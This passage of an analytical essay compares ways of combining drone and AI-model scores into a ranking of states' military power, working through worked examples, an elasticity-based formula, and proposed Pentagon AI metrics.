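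Industrial capacity matters for a ranking of states in 2026 under either view. Binder's view implies that the countries with the most machine tools start with a large advantage, while Jones and Tonetti's implies that armies will depend on more or less ordinary factories for decades. A lead in models could replace an industrial base only if full automation arrived and one country stayed years ahead.

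### Adding scores or multiplying them

Anyone who combines drones and models into a single ranking has to decide how much one can make up for the other, and that choice can reverse the order. In an invented example, an analyst scores two states from 0 to 10.

| Rule | State A: drones 9, models 2 | State B: drones 5, models 5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 11 | 10 | A |
| Multiply the scores | 18 | 25 | B |
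| Use the lower score | 2 | 5 | B |

Adding a state's drone score to its model score treats a point for drones as a perfect substitute for a point for models. Multiplying the scores makes each point for drones worth more to a state with good models. Using only the lower score assumes that strength in one can't compensate at all for weakness in the other.

Jones and Tonetti's formula covers all three rules and the cases between them. With equal weights for drones and models, σ is infinite for adding, one for multiplying, and zero for using the lower score. The two states tie when σ is about 2.5. One study that Jones and Tonetti cite estimates σ for workers and machines at 0.4 to 0.5, which would put State B well ahead if drones and models behaved the same way. But they may not, and estimating σ for them would require data from many wars between states with different mixes of the two.

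Another weakness of adding is that the result depends on arbitrary scales. If the analyst scored models from 0 to 20 instead, State A would have 9 + 4 = 13 and State B would have 5 + 10 = 15, so the leader would change although neither country had changed. Multiplying avoids this because the new scale would double both products. But multiplying also gives zero to any state that scores zero for either factories or models. Ukraine has no frontier laboratory, so if the model score measured what a state's companies have built, the formula would give Ukraine no military AI power, which would be absurd. The score would have to measure the models a state's forces can use, including foreign and open-weight ones.

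The evidence suggests multiplying where drones and AI do the same job and adding where they do different ones. Guidance software is worth nothing without a drone to carry it, but a model that breaks into a network doesn't need a drone, and a hand-flown drone doesn't need a model. A simple formula can include both kinds of effect:

power = D + M + kDM

Here D is the drone score, M is the model score, and k measures how much each adds to the value of the other. State A's total is 11 + 18k and State B's is 10 + 25k, so State B leads once k exceeds one seventh. In 2024, only 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance, so k would have been close to zero. It should rise as more drones carry software that benefits from better models, so the ranking could reverse without any change in either state's scores.

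Daniels and Chang (2021) argue more generally in *National Power After AI* that new technology changes the "coefficients" of power, meaning how much each ingredient counts, and that no universal measure has worked because power depends on the contest. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its economic output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one. A single k would have the same weakness, since the right value would differ between a trench war and a blockade of Taiwan.

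Leaving out an input can matter as much as choosing the wrong rule for combining them. If organization also multiplies the result, and State A scores 8 on it to State B's 5, State A is ahead again, 144 to 125.

Scharre calls for new ways to assess military power, partly because the US Navy counts ships and the Air Force counts aircraft, but neither count usually includes small drones. He thinks this understates what a force can do. He considers digital measures far more important, though. He wants the Pentagon to track how much computing power it has and uses, how much data it holds, how many people use AI each month and how much text the models process for them. He also wants it to test whether AI has made the work faster, cheaper or more accurate.

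That last test is the most valuable because usage figures are easy to inflate. The Pentagon reports that more than one million of the three million people with access to its AI models have used them, but that count could include people who tried one once. An office that needs to raise its figures can have a model summarize documents that nobody will read. Outsiders also couldn't check such numbers for China, so the numbers would be more useful for managing one's own forces than for comparing states.

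Scharre's list also counts drones and computing power separately and does not show whether one improves the other. An army could measure this directly by installing a new version of the software on half of a batch of identical drones, assigning all the drones at random to the same crews, and comparing the hit rates of the two halves. A state whose software kept raising its hit rate would be turning AI into military power, even if it had not trained the model that helped write the code.
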